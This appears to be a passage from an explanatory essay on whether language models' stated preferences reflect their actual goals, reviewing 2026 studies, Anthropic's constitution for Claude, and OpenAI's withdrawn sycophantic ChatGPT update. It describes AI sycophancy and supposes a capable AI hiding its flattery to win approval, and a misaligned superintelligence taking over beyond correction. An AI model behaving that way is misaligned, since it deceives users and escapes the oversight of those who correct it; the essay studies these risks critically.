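A gap of 2.3 between the two values of *b* gives an exchange rate of ten to one when *a* = 1, and about a hundred to one when *a* = 0.5. A modest bias or error can therefore produce an extreme exchange rate.

The curve often fitted the models' choices well, and it implies that saving two million people instead of one million is worth no more than saving two people instead of one. Greenblatt's critic thought a superintelligence would lack this scope insensitivity, but present models seem to have it, at least when they answer questionnaires. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed, which slightly supports Ngo's expectation that AI systems will be conservative about their values.

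Critics have since questioned what the scores measure. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) had five models make the same kinds of choices during tasks such as writing a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay. The broad order of the models' preferences stayed the same, but their exchange rates between outcomes changed by a median factor of 2.47. A rate of ten to one in one setting might be four to one or twenty-five to one in another.

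In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they said they preferred. They told seven models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the writing done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of better work, because what they wrote after a direct appeal for more effort won 76.8% of comparisons. They also did worse work when winning would fund something plainly harmful.

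These results weaken the case that GPT-4o would sacrifice Americans if it could, but they equally weaken any hope based on a model's stated concern for human life. A model may devote no resources to a preference it reports in a questionnaire. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) similarly found that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty describe their later actions much better than their stated preferences do.

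The people whose lives the model ranks in the questionnaires never get to express a preference, so the results don't show a system serving either a momentary wish or a considered preference. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) came closer to that in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, which studied how models estimate what a particular person wants. If a model estimates that Ruth would pay $20 for a lamp and $12 for a clock, it should also estimate that she would pay $8 to exchange the clock for the lamp. Ford and colleagues found that no single set of values could faithfully reproduce the models' answers to such questions. People are inconsistent, so an accurate picture of a person might be too. Still, an AI that acted on such estimates could treat Ruth differently depending on how it worded the question.

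### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Some developers now tell their models to consider more than what people want in the moment. In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, Anthropic warns that technology can easily serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests, and says it doesn't want Claude to do this. Claude should avoid flattery and should not encourage people to rely on it in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so relying on Claude is fine unless they have said they want to improve their own skills. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to provide it while also caring that the person has other sources of support. Anthropic is also wary of paternalism and asks Claude to respect people's right to make their own decisions.

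This is fairly close to the kind of caring that Soares thought an AI was unlikely to acquire by chance, and a developer is now deliberately aiming at it. Joe Carlsmith, who had argued that an AI's motives needn't be exactly right, helped write the constitution. But describing a motive is much easier than instilling it. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations from the month before Anthropic published the constitution, so their results don't show how well a model trained on the final text would follow it. Claude must also judge for itself what a person would endorse on reflection.

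### While people can still object

Users who dislike a chatbot's advice can ignore it or go elsewhere, and developers can retrain a model that behaves badly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it was too sycophantic. Neither users nor developers could correct a misaligned superintelligence that had taken over. While such correction is possible, a system that cares about people and one that only does what satisfies its developers will behave alike in most conversations. Good behaviour from present models is therefore weak evidence about the goals of a much more capable AI.

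The failures of present AI systems are weak evidence too. A chatbot may flatter a woman who has quarrelled with her sister because it can't predict what she will think of the quarrel in a year. A more capable chatbot should be more honest with her if it is aiming at her considered opinion, but if it is aiming at her approval, its flattery should be harder to notice, and she may never find anything to complain about. Sharma and colleagues only learned that people regretted sending certain messages because those people went back and told Claude.
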